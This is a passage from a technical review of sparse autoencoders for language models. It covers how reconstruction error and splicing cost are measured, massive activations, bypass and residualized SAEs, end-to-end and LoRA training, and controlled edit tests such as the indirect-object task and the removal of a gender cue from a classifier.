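The Gemma figures in the table come from SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves. Google DeepMind also offers ready-made SAEs for download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides them for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and for some layers of Gemma-2-27B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) does the same for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

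The loss from inserting reconstructions varies across the SAEs in each collection, and Lieberum and colleagues published evaluation results for each SAE separately. In Gemma Scope 2, a user can choose between the residual stream and the output of an attention layer or MLP, between about 16,000 and 1 million latents, and between target L0 values from 10 to 150. Reconstructions that use 10 latents per activation will generally degrade the model more than those that use 150. The site also matters, because replacing the residual stream can disrupt more of the model's computation than replacing one MLP's output.

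The damage from inserting reconstructions also depends on the text. If an SAE does little damage on web pages, that is weak evidence that it will work equally well in a conversation. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training the SAEs on the models' own answers to user prompts. They also trained a few SAEs further to preserve the model's predictions when it runs on their reconstructions.

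A low FVU can be misleading in these collections. When Delisle and Tan recalculated FVU without each model's dominant direction, it rose by no more than about 5% in the median case for the first Gemma Scope, but roughly doubled for Gemma Scope 2.

### Generated text and tasks

Next-token loss is easy to measure but several steps removed from what users notice. Bhalla and colleagues therefore checked whether models still wrote coherent text when they ran on unedited reconstructions. They also measured the size of the error, dividing its length by the length of the original activation:

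$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The reconstruction error was 0.38 for a Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 1.64 for an SAE on GPT-2 small. An SAE that always returned a vector of zeros would have an error of 1, so the GPT-2 small SAE did worse than that. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B generally rated the models' text about as coherent as usual.

The model rescales each activation to a standard size before passing it to a layer, which may explain the GPT-2 result. A reconstruction with the right direction but 2.64 times the original length would have a normalised error of 1.64, yet the next layer would still receive nearly the same input. If something like this happened, the normalised error exaggerates the damage.

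The coherence ratings are a lenient test, however. Bhalla and colleagues used 210 open-ended prompts, such as unfinished sentences about a holiday or a favourite song, and let the models write only 30 tokens. The ratings covered grammar, consistency and relevance. A model could lose many facts, or its ability to do arithmetic, and still complete such a sentence well. The judge's scores also matched human ratings less closely for GPT-2 small (a correlation of 0.71) than for the larger models.

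Testing the model on longer outputs might reveal more damage. Researchers normally use existing text to measure how much inserted reconstructions degrade the model's predictions, so the model sees the correct previous words at every step. When the model generates its own text, an early mistake stays in the context and can lead to more mistakes. Tasks that depend on a long series of correct steps can fail completely, as they did for Jin and colleagues' robot model.

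### Replacing several layers at once

Some experiments need SAEs at more than one layer, such as those that follow a concept through the model or remove it wherever it appears. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) inserted ordinary SAEs, each with 160 active latents, at four, five or seven layers between layer 2 and layer 26 of Gemma-2-9B. The loss rose by between 1.59 and 2.37 nats, which makes perplexity 5 to 11 times as high. Delisle and Tan found a rise of 0.08 nats for a single middle layer of the same model, although they used different SAEs and different text.

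A natural explanation is that errors snowball. The first SAE distorts the activations, the model computes the next layers from the distorted version, and the second SAE receives an input unlike those it saw in training. To test whether the layers make each other worse, Poduval and colleagues compare the joint cost for a set of layers *S* with the sum of the costs of replacing each layer alone:

$$\text{overinteraction} = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

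If replacing each of two layers alone raises the loss by 1 nat, and replacing both together raises it by 1.5 nats, the overinteraction is −0.5. A positive value would mean that replacing both together raises the loss by more than the sum of the separate increases.

In Pythia-1.4B, replacing layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 together with reconstructions from ordinary SAEs did much less damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone, especially when few latents were active. Some of the single-layer replacements must therefore have done substantial damage already. The likely reason is that the SAEs' errors overlap. If two SAEs both fail to capture the same information, the model can lose it only once. Distorted inputs from earlier replacements may still add to the damage, but in this model they did not make the total exceed the sum.

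Poduval and colleagues also tried giving every SAE the activation from an undisturbed run of the model, which they call teacher forcing. This removes the problem of distorted inputs, but the result is easy to misread. If the software overwrites the residual stream at every token, the reconstruction at the last chosen layer erases the effect of all the earlier ones. For ordinary SAEs, the measured loss therefore comes only from replacing that last layer, however many layers the experiment covers.

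#### Residualized SAEs

Because the residual stream carries information forward, separate SAEs learn to describe the same information again and again. A residualized SAE describes only what is new. Poduval and colleagues fit a linear map, with matrix *A* and constant *c*, that predicts the activation $h_2$ at a later layer from the activation $h_1$ at an earlier one. They train the later SAE on the part the map gets wrong:

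$$r = h_2 - (A h_1 + c)$$

To rebuild the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier reconstruction and add the SAE's version of *r*:

$$\hat{h}_2 = A\hat{h}_1 + c + \hat{r}$$

To see how this helps, suppose each activation is a single number. The earlier activation is 10, the later one is 21, and the map doubles its input. The prediction is 20, so the later SAE has to encode only the remaining 1. If the earlier reconstruction is 9 instead of 10, the error carries forward and the later activation becomes 19. An ordinary SAE would then have to encode 19 instead of the usual 21. The residualized SAE subtracts the new prediction, 18, and still has to encode only 1. Adding its output back to the prediction gives 19, which is still 2 below the original activation, but the earlier error hasn't caused any further error in the later reconstruction.

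In Gemma-2-9B, residualized SAEs raised loss by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, about half the increase with ordinary SAEs. Perplexity was still two to three times its normal value. In Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs did better when very few latents were active, and residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320. With 80 or more active latents, residualized SAEs also had overinteraction much closer to zero, so single-layer tests predicted the joint damage more accurately.

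The improvement came despite worse reconstructions. In Pythia-1.4B, residualized SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary ones. Poduval and colleagues conclude that the new method keeps more of the information that later layers use. But part of the gain may simply come from using more latents. The reconstruction at the last layer builds on the codes of all the earlier SAEs, so with four layers it can draw on up to four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE has at that layer.

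### Fidelity and precise edits

Inserting unedited reconstructions tests whether an SAE keeps what the model needs for ordinary text. If they raise the model's average loss a lot, full replacement is a poor choice whatever the edit. A small increase is less conclusive, partly because it is an average. An increase of 0.08 nats could come from a slight increase on every token, or from an increase of 8 nats on 1% of tokens and none on the rest. In the second case, the model would give each of the affected tokens about one three-thousandth of its normal probability. If those tokens were mostly chemical formulas or words in a rare language, the model would be useless for those purposes but normal for everything else.

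How much performance the model loses when a reconstruction is inserted also depends only on the reconstruction, not on how the SAE divides it into latents. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could have a separate latent for every possible activation and reconstruct all of them perfectly. Inserting its reconstructions would not reduce the model's performance, but nobody could use it to change one concept and leave the others alone, because each latent would represent the whole activation.

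Real SAEs with high fidelity can also perform badly on an edit. Poduval and colleagues tested whether switching off latents linked to a misleading cue would stop a classifier from relying on it without harming the classifier's real task. In Pythia-1.4B with 160 active latents, residualized SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary ones when reconstructions replaced the activations at all four layers. They did worse on the cue-removal test, scoring −0.022 against 0.035 when the researchers switched off a fixed number of latents across all layers, and −0.124 against −0.013 when they switched off that number in each layer. Residualized SAEs did better, however, on a test of whether switching off one concept's latents mainly affects that concept's classifier, again with 160 active latents and with every layer edited.

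## What the reconstruction error contains and how it can be reduced

Inserting a reconstruction harms the model because the reconstruction lacks part of the original activation. If the missing part is a simple distortion, a small correction could undo it. Engineers can repair less of the harm if the missing part is information that no latent represents.

### Comparing the error with random noise

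In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors in GPT-2 small do more harm than random errors of the same size. For each token, Gurnee measured the distance between the residual-stream activation and its reconstruction, then moved the activation the same distance in a random direction. Inserting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random move did, measured by KL divergence.

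Part of this gap came from the choice of comparison. Activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in most others, so a purely random move is mostly in directions that later layers may ignore. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and again found that reconstructions did more damage than purely random moves. Random moves that matched how real activations vary generally did damage closer to that of the reconstructions. The two were nearly equal at layer 6, but the results differed considerably between layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write that the effect disappears with a fairer baseline, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

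Another experiment suggests that GPT-2 responds to reconstructions much as it does to real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved an activation towards a target in small steps and recorded the step at which the model's output changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 for a real activation, 41.5 for the SAE's reconstruction of that activation, and 52.5 for a random target. The small delay for reconstructions suggests that they lose some information. Full replacement may therefore do harm more because the reconstruction is incomplete than because it is an unnatural input.

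### Linear and nonlinear error

Some of the error is a linear function of the activation. If an SAE always returns 90% of one entry of the activation, the error in that entry is always a tenth of its original value, so a linear map can predict it exactly. But if a latent reconstructs an entry perfectly when the entry is at least 1 and stays at zero below that, the error equals the entry when the entry is below 1 and is zero otherwise, which no linear map can reproduce.

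Engels and colleagues measured how much of the error is of the predictable kind. They fitted a matrix *B* that predicts the error from the original activation, and called the remainder *n* the nonlinear error:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + n$$

They fitted *B* on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The linear part explained 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The error's squared length was even easier to predict, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70–95% of its variance for most SAEs. The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as those for smaller SAEs.

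At the middle layers of both Gemma models, widening the SAE while keeping the number of active latents (L0) fixed reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part about the same size. Using more active latents did reduce the nonlinear part. If this pattern continues, wider SAEs alone will never make reconstructions exact, and the remaining option is to use more active latents.

One explanation is that the linear error contains more concepts for which the SAE has not yet learned latents than the nonlinear error does. To test this, Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error of one Gemma-2-9B SAE. The new SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and a language model's descriptions of its latents were about 5 percentage points more accurate. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

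Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the increase in loss caused by the splice shrank roughly in proportion to that part's size. However, edits to latents cannot change the part added back, just as they cannot change the error in an error-preserving edit.

Engels and colleagues also kept the decoder of each SAE and replaced its encoder with a slower search for the best code with the same number of active latents. This lowered the total FVU by only 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error. A poor choice of latents by the encoder is therefore not the main cause of the error.

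### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is a distortion with a known cause, the L1 penalty. Consider an SAE with a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and an activation that lies along that direction with value *a*. The SAE's loss for a latent value *z* is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the best value is 2.8, although 3 would give a perfect reconstruction. The penalty lowers every active latent by the same amount, so weak latents lose a larger share of their value, and any latent below $\lambda/2$ is set to zero.

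Gated SAEs address shrinkage by using separate parameters to select the active latents and to set their magnitudes, and by applying the L1 penalty only to the selection. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs don't use an L1 penalty.

Engels and colleagues still found that the Gemma Scope reconstructions, which come from JumpReLU SAEs, were about 10% shorter than the original activations. This shrinkage can occur without an L1 penalty. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and makes up 20% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction's length is √0.8, or about 89%, of the original. The linear error also includes more than a uniform loss of length, which would make the predicted error point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The measured similarity was around 0.5.

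### How one direction hides the error

An SAE can have a low FVU even if it reconstructs most directions poorly, because in many models a single direction accounts for most of the variance. This is caused by massive activations, extremely large values that early MLPs write into a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens, often the first.

Delisle and Tan show how the total FVU divides. If *w* is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then

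$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{dominant} + (1 - w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{rest}$$

The SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported FVU is about (1 − *w*) times the FVU outside that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 99.888%. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported FVU. Little of the difference between ordinary sentences lies along the dominant direction, so the FVU outside it is more useful for editing.

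Some SAE developers leave the massive activations out of training. This makes FVU a more accurate measure of reconstruction on ordinary tokens, but the resulting SAEs can fail badly on the excluded tokens. Delisle and Tan tested an SAE from the Qwen-Scope collection with 50 active latents at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. Its FVU was 1.02 over all tokens, slightly worse than always returning the average activation, but 0.24 without the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations. In GPT-2, inserting an SAE trained without such tokens gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. Anyone who uses such an SAE for full replacement should therefore leave the extreme tokens unedited.

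### Why training runs find different latents

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights learn partly different latents. Delisle and Tan count a latent as recurring if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one in the other SAE. In GPT-2, 47% of all latents recurred, compared with only 5.5% of the 50 latents that raise the model's loss most when switched off. Delisle and Tan had expected these most important latents to recur most often.

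The dominant direction explains this. Suppose an activation is 100 times a direction *v* of length 1. An SAE could rebuild it with a single latent along *v*. It could also use two latents at 60 degrees to *v*, tilted opposite ways along some perpendicular direction *u*:

$$d_+ = 0.5v + 0.87u, \qquad d_- = 0.5v - 0.87u$$

Setting both latents to 100 gives 100*v*, because their components along *u* cancel. Switching one off leaves 50*v* + 87*u*, with the *u* component no longer cancelled. The resulting damage makes such latents look important, but *u* could be any direction perpendicular to *v*, and it differs between training runs.

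TopK training does not favour the single latent over the pair, since both solutions are exact and use few latents. An L1 penalty, which also causes shrinkage, does favour it, because the single latent has a value of 100 while the pair adds up to 200. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and the error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. For ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the share was 95–100% in all eight models tested.

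The result depends on how researchers measure importance. In GPT-2, ignoring the loss at the first position when ranking latents raised the recurring share from 5.5% to 70%, with no retraining. Replacing a latent's value with another of its usual non-zero values, rather than with zero, raised the share to 83%. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan recommend excluding from the ranking any latent noticeably aligned with the dominant direction. This removes 0.7–3.9% of the latents, and 77.5–96% of the top 50 among the rest recur.

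### The bypass SAE

Delisle and Tan also propose a way to train new SAEs. They remove the dominant direction from each activation, train an SAE on what is left, and add the original component back to the reconstruction. If *v* is the dominant direction and activations have their mean subtracted, the result is

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{SAE}\big(x - (v^\top x)\,v\big) + (v^\top x)\,v$$

The only extra information is one number per token, $v^\top x$. The table gives results for nine models, where "Top 50 recurring" is the average share of the 50 most important latents that appear in another training run.

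| Model | Variance on dominant direction | FVU | FVU outside that direction | Top 50 recurring, standard → bypass | Fall in splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 5.5% → 73% | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 47.5% → 81% | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 13% → 83% | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 6% → 92% | 10.4% |
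| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 4% → 95.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 39.5% → 94.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 6% → 99.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 87% → 93.5% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 92% → 94.5% | 2.8% |

The bypass makes the important latents much more reproducible in most models, but Qwen is the only one where it greatly reduces the damage from inserting reconstructions, with the splice cost falling from 0.115 to 0.065. This may be because standard SAEs use more latents for the dominant direction in Qwen on most tokens. On the rare tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents have some alignment with that direction in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. On ordinary tokens, the number is about 1 in Pythia-1.4B, 3 in GPT-2 and 27 in Qwen, so the bypass frees many latents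 for other uses in Qwen but very few in the other two models.

Edits to latents cannot remove the component along *v*, because it no longer passes through the code. This probably matters little for most edits. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on the activations of eight models, and removing the dominant direction changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The model still depends on this component, however, as replacing it with its average value raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

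### The agreement-edit test

Delisle and Tan tested whether their latents could change the model's choice of verb, because a more reproducible latent is not necessarily more useful for editing. In a phrase such as "The key near the cabinet", changing "key" to "keys" should switch the model's prediction for the next word from "is" to "are", but changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" should not.

They selected up to five of the 50 most important latents, copied their values from the sentence with the new subject, and kept the original reconstruction error. An edit counted as a success if it switched the verb and if the verb did not switch when they copied the same latents from the sentence with the other noun changed. They also tried doubling the change in each latent. The table gives average success rates, with the rate for the doubled edit after the slash.

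| Model | Standard ranking | Latents aligned with the dominant direction excluded | Bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% / 0% | 9.0% / 49% | 7.1% / 49% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% / 0% | 32% / 73% | 37.5% / 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% / 0.5% | 4.2% / 47% | 2.0% / 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% / 79% | 65% / 79% | 64% / 78% |

The standard ranking is useless for this task in the four models where the dominant direction distorts it. Both remedies help in three of them, but at normal strength the edits still fail more than 90% of the time in GPT-2 and Qwen. Copying more latents hardly helps. In GPT-2, copying five latents instead of one raises the success rate from 8.7% to 9.0%.

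Doubling the edit works much better, perhaps because the chosen latents capture only part of what marks a subject as singular or plural. The rest of the activation, including the reconstruction error, still comes from the original sentence, and a doubled edit can outweigh it. A separate test edited the reconstruction and discarded the error. Its success rate at normal strength was higher, at 34% for GPT-2 with the aligned latents excluded and 26% with the bypass. That test also used different prompts and a different rule for choosing latents, so the improvement may not come from discarding the error.

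The second test included a harder task, changing which of two people receives an object. The success rate was at most 12% in GPT-2 and below 4% in the other seven models. The low rates may be partly due to how Delisle and Tan chose the candidate latents. They took the 50 that ranked highest by their effect on ordinary Wikipedia text, and these may not include the latents needed to track names.

### Training the SAE on the model's predictions

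A different approach is to change what the SAE learns to preserve. Ordinary training penalises every error of the same length equally, even if one error changes the model's next word and another has no effect. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead train the SAE on the model's output. They insert each reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ with the normal predictions *y*:

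$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \sum_i z_i$$

The second term is the usual L1 penalty, with φ setting its strength. The model's weights stay fixed. This method, called end-to-end training, no longer requires the reconstruction to resemble the original activation.

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as standard SAEs with the same number of active latents. A standard SAE needed 69 active latents to keep the loss increase at 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. Giving the standard SAE more latents or twice the training data did not noticeably narrow the gap.

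The danger is that the SAE could get the right predictions by the wrong route. It might use a direction that the original model ignores, or uses for something else, because later layers happen to turn it into the right output. An edit to such a latent would then say little about how the model normally works. In Braun and colleagues' tests, activations after an end-to-end SAE did differ much more from the original ones at every later layer than they did after a standard SAE. They therefore added a term that keeps the later activations close to normal:

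$$\mathcal{L}_{e2e+ds} = \mathcal{L}_{e2e} + \frac{\beta}{L - l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here *l* is the SAE's layer, *L* is the number of layers, β sets the strength of the new term, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer *k* without and with the SAE. With this term, an SAE with 37 active latents had a splice cost of 0.125, and in the last layers the activations were about as close to normal as with a standard SAE.

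Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as a standard SAE. The difference can be much larger in practice because engineers usually collect activations once, running the model only up to the SAE's layer, and reuse them to train many SAEs. End-to-end training has to run the whole model forwards and part of it backwards for each SAE.

### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen found that most of this cost is avoidable. His method trains the SAE in the ordinary way and adds the model's predictions to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5–10% of a typical training run:

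$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The software recalculates α for every batch and treats it as a constant when it updates the SAE. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, α is 500, so each term contributes 100 after halving and the total is still 200. Because the total is unchanged, a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training still has about the right strength. Training on KL divergence alone gave nearly the same loss but much less accurate reconstructions.

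The fine-tune reduced the increase in the model's loss caused by replacing activations with SAE reconstructions by 20–50%, and took about half as long as full end-to-end training on the same amount of data. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat end-to-end training for SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active latents. It did worse with 20, where training had not fully converged.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

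Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE alone and train the model around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to a weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W_0 x + ABx$$

Training changes only *A* and *B*, which are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W_0$. The loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the adapted model with the SAE inserted and those of the original model without it. With JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapt only the layers after the SAE, because changing earlier layers would change the SAE's input and therefore the number of active latents.

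For Gemma Scope SAEs, LoRA training on 15 million tokens reduced the increase in loss caused by inserting the SAE by 30–55%. Adapting only the next layer achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later ones. On Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues found that reaching a loss of 2.57 with the SAE inserted took 12 hours with LoRA and 243 hours with end-to-end training. On Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA was faster at first, but end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss.

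The method can also make several SAEs usable together. In Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs inserted and from 2.60 to 2.25 with one, so inserting seven still does substantial damage after adaptation.

Benchmark scores give a more practical measure of what the adapters recover. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the three Gemma-2 models scored as follows:

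| Model | Original | With SAE | With SAE and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% |

The adapters recovered only about a quarter to a third of the lost accuracy, less than one might expect from how much they reduced the loss added by splicing in the SAE. Using them also removes one advantage of SAE editing, which is that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If an engineer is going to train adapters anyway, fine-tuning the model directly for the desired behaviour becomes a more competitive alternative.

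### Why the gains do not add up

Karvonen tried combining these methods on the same SAE. The KL fine-tune, LoRA on the model and small correction layers after the SAE each lowered the loss, but adding a second method after the first helped very little, so they appear to fix the same error.

That error must be fairly simple, because adding a small linear correction or a small MLP to the SAE's output gave roughly 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole SAE. A rank-2 LoRA correction to the SAE itself, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, gave more than half. The error may overlap with the linear error that Engels and colleagues found, although linearly correcting a reconstruction differs from predicting the error from the original activation. Since fine-tuning removes at most about half of the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions, the rest of the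 increase must have other causes.

### Lower splice cost and better edits

Karvonen used SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, to check whether reducing the loss added by splicing in reconstructions also makes edits more precise, and got mixed results. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about something and leave related facts alone, but did worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. Fine-tuned TopK SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with smaller and less consistent changes. SAEs trained end to end from the start did clearly worse on several tests, including both of these, even though splicing in their reconstructions added a similar amount of loss. Karvonen suggests this may be because end-to-end training processes neighbouring tokens together rather than in shuffled order, but increasing the batch size from 2 to 32 during fine-tuning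 made little difference.

Chen and colleagues report better results for LoRA. With one TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the best score for removing a misleading cue rose from 0.448 to 0.526. They also steered the model by strengthening four latents, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, and measured how much this raised the probability the model assigned to texts on those subjects. The effect was larger in the adapted model for all four latents, by 0.4 to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, with little or no increase on unrelated texts. LoRA leaves the latents unchanged, while the other methods change them, which might explain why its results were more consistent. But the first test used a single SAE and the second only four latents, and the steering gains are small.

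Edits can also improve without any change in how much the reconstructions degrade the model's performance. In the agreement test on Pythia-1.4B, excluding the latents aligned with the dominant direction raised the success rate from 0% to 32% with the same SAE and reconstructions.

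## Edits whose correct result is known in advance

Researchers can score an edit precisely when they know what a perfect edit would do. If they change the subject of a sentence from "key" to "keys", for example, the verb should switch from "is" to "are". The simplest case is removing a concept *c* from a classifier. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines a perfect removal by comparing the edited classifier $M'$ with the original $M$:

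$$M'(x) \neq M(x)\ \text{ if } M(x) = c, \qquad M'(x) = M(x)\ \text{ otherwise}$$

An edit can fall short of this by leaving the concept in place or by changing other answers, and most controlled tests measure both.

### The indirect-object task

Makelov and colleagues tested edits on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Each sentence has three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject, whose name appears twice (John), and which of the two comes first. The experimenter can find the activations that an edit from Mary to Anna should produce by running the model on the same sentence with Anna's name in place of Mary's.

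Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified which attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) GPT-2 uses for this task. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass that information on, and a third group copies the other name to the output. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on these heads' activations and edited all the heads with the same role together to strengthen the effect.

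They also needed a ceiling, since a poor result could mean that no set of directions would work. They therefore used the labels to build a "supervised dictionary", which has one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for Mary as indirect object is the average activation over sentences where she has that role, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{IO=Mary} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid IO = Mary] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

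The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three such vectors, one per attribute. To replace Mary with Anna, the experimenter swaps one vector for another:

$$x' = x - u_{IO=Mary} + u_{IO=Anna}$$

This leaves the rest of the activation alone, as an error-preserving edit does.

### Sufficiency, necessity and edit accuracy

The tests measure performance by the logit difference, the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the other one. It averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model, a difference that makes "Mary" about 27 times as likely as "John".

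Sufficiency is the average logit difference with reconstructions inserted, divided by the normal average. It is a version of loss recovered for a single task. Necessity turns the leakage test into a score:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|LD_{error} - LD_{average}|}{|LD_{normal} - LD_{average}|}$$

Here $LD_{average}$ is the logit difference with the average activation alone, and $LD_{error}$ is the logit difference when the reconstruction error is added to that activation. If the logit difference is normally 3.3, but 0.3 with the average activation and 0.9 with the error added, necessity is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8. It is 0.2 short of 1 because the reconstruction left out some information about the names.

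Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next token as it does with the target sentence's whole activation inserted. Supervised edits reached more than 80% wherever the measure was informative. It was often uninformative for edits to the subject's name, because the model usually made the right prediction without an edit.

SAE latents come without labels, so Makelov and colleagues needed a way to choose which ones to change. One method searched greedily for the changes that would bring the original activation closest to the target. The other ranked latents by how well their activity matched an attribute value, such as "the indirect object is Mary". They mostly allowed two changes, one removal and one addition, to match the supervised edit.

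A limit on the number of latents doesn't guarantee a precise edit, since one latent could stand for a whole combination of names and order. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured the size of each edit by how much of the reconstruction it removed. In the notation used here, a latent's share is

$$w_i = \frac{z_i\, d_i^\top(\hat{x} - b_{dec})}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_{dec}\rVert_2^2}$$

The shares of all active latents add up to 1, so an edit that removes a total share close to 1 has replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

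### How SAEs compared with the ceiling

The result depended on the SAE's training data and design. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task had good sufficiency and necessity, but those with ReLU and an L1 penalty were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. Gated and TopK SAEs were nearly as good at editing as the dictionary, especially when the greedy search chose the latents. The TopK SAEs had three active latents per activation, the same number of parts as a supervised reconstruction.

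SAEs trained on general web text did worse than task-specific SAEs on every test. In the May 2024 version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues report that edits using these SAEs often had to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect, and sometimes removed almost the whole reconstruction. The web-text SAEs did about as well as task-specific SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values.

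This is a poor result for the kind of SAE people would normally use to edit a model, but the ones tested were not strong examples. Most had only 2 to 12 active latents and recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss, and the researchers had not tuned them extensively. The good editing results for gated and TopK designs come from task-specific SAEs, so they don't show whether a newer general-purpose SAE would also approach the ceiling.

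Even a task-specific SAE can lack a latent for something the model uses. In one attention head, removing either the indirect object's name or the subject's changed the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs reliably learned latents for the indirect object's name but few for the subject's. Makelov and colleagues suspected the cause was that the indirect object's vectors were slightly longer. When they shrank those vectors and trained new SAEs, these learned more latents for the subject. An SAE trained to minimise squared error can thus favour a large signal over a smaller one that affects the model's output just as much.

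### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE latents to correct a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting a person's profession from a short biography. Gender predicts profession perfectly in the training data, where, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier can therefore score well on that data by detecting gender, but it then fails on male nurses and female professors.

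SHIFT finds the latents that most affect the classifier's output, and a person then inspects them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the person switches off those that respond to something irrelevant, such as feminine pronouns. The person judges each latent by what it responds to, so the method doesn't require biographies of male nurses.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports results for SHIFT with an ordinary SAE on a test set where gender and profession are unrelated. The edited classifier predicted the correct profession 88.5% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that did not use gender. Marks and colleagues also found that switching off latents worked significantly better than switching off neurons, even though they gave the neuron method an unfair advantage.

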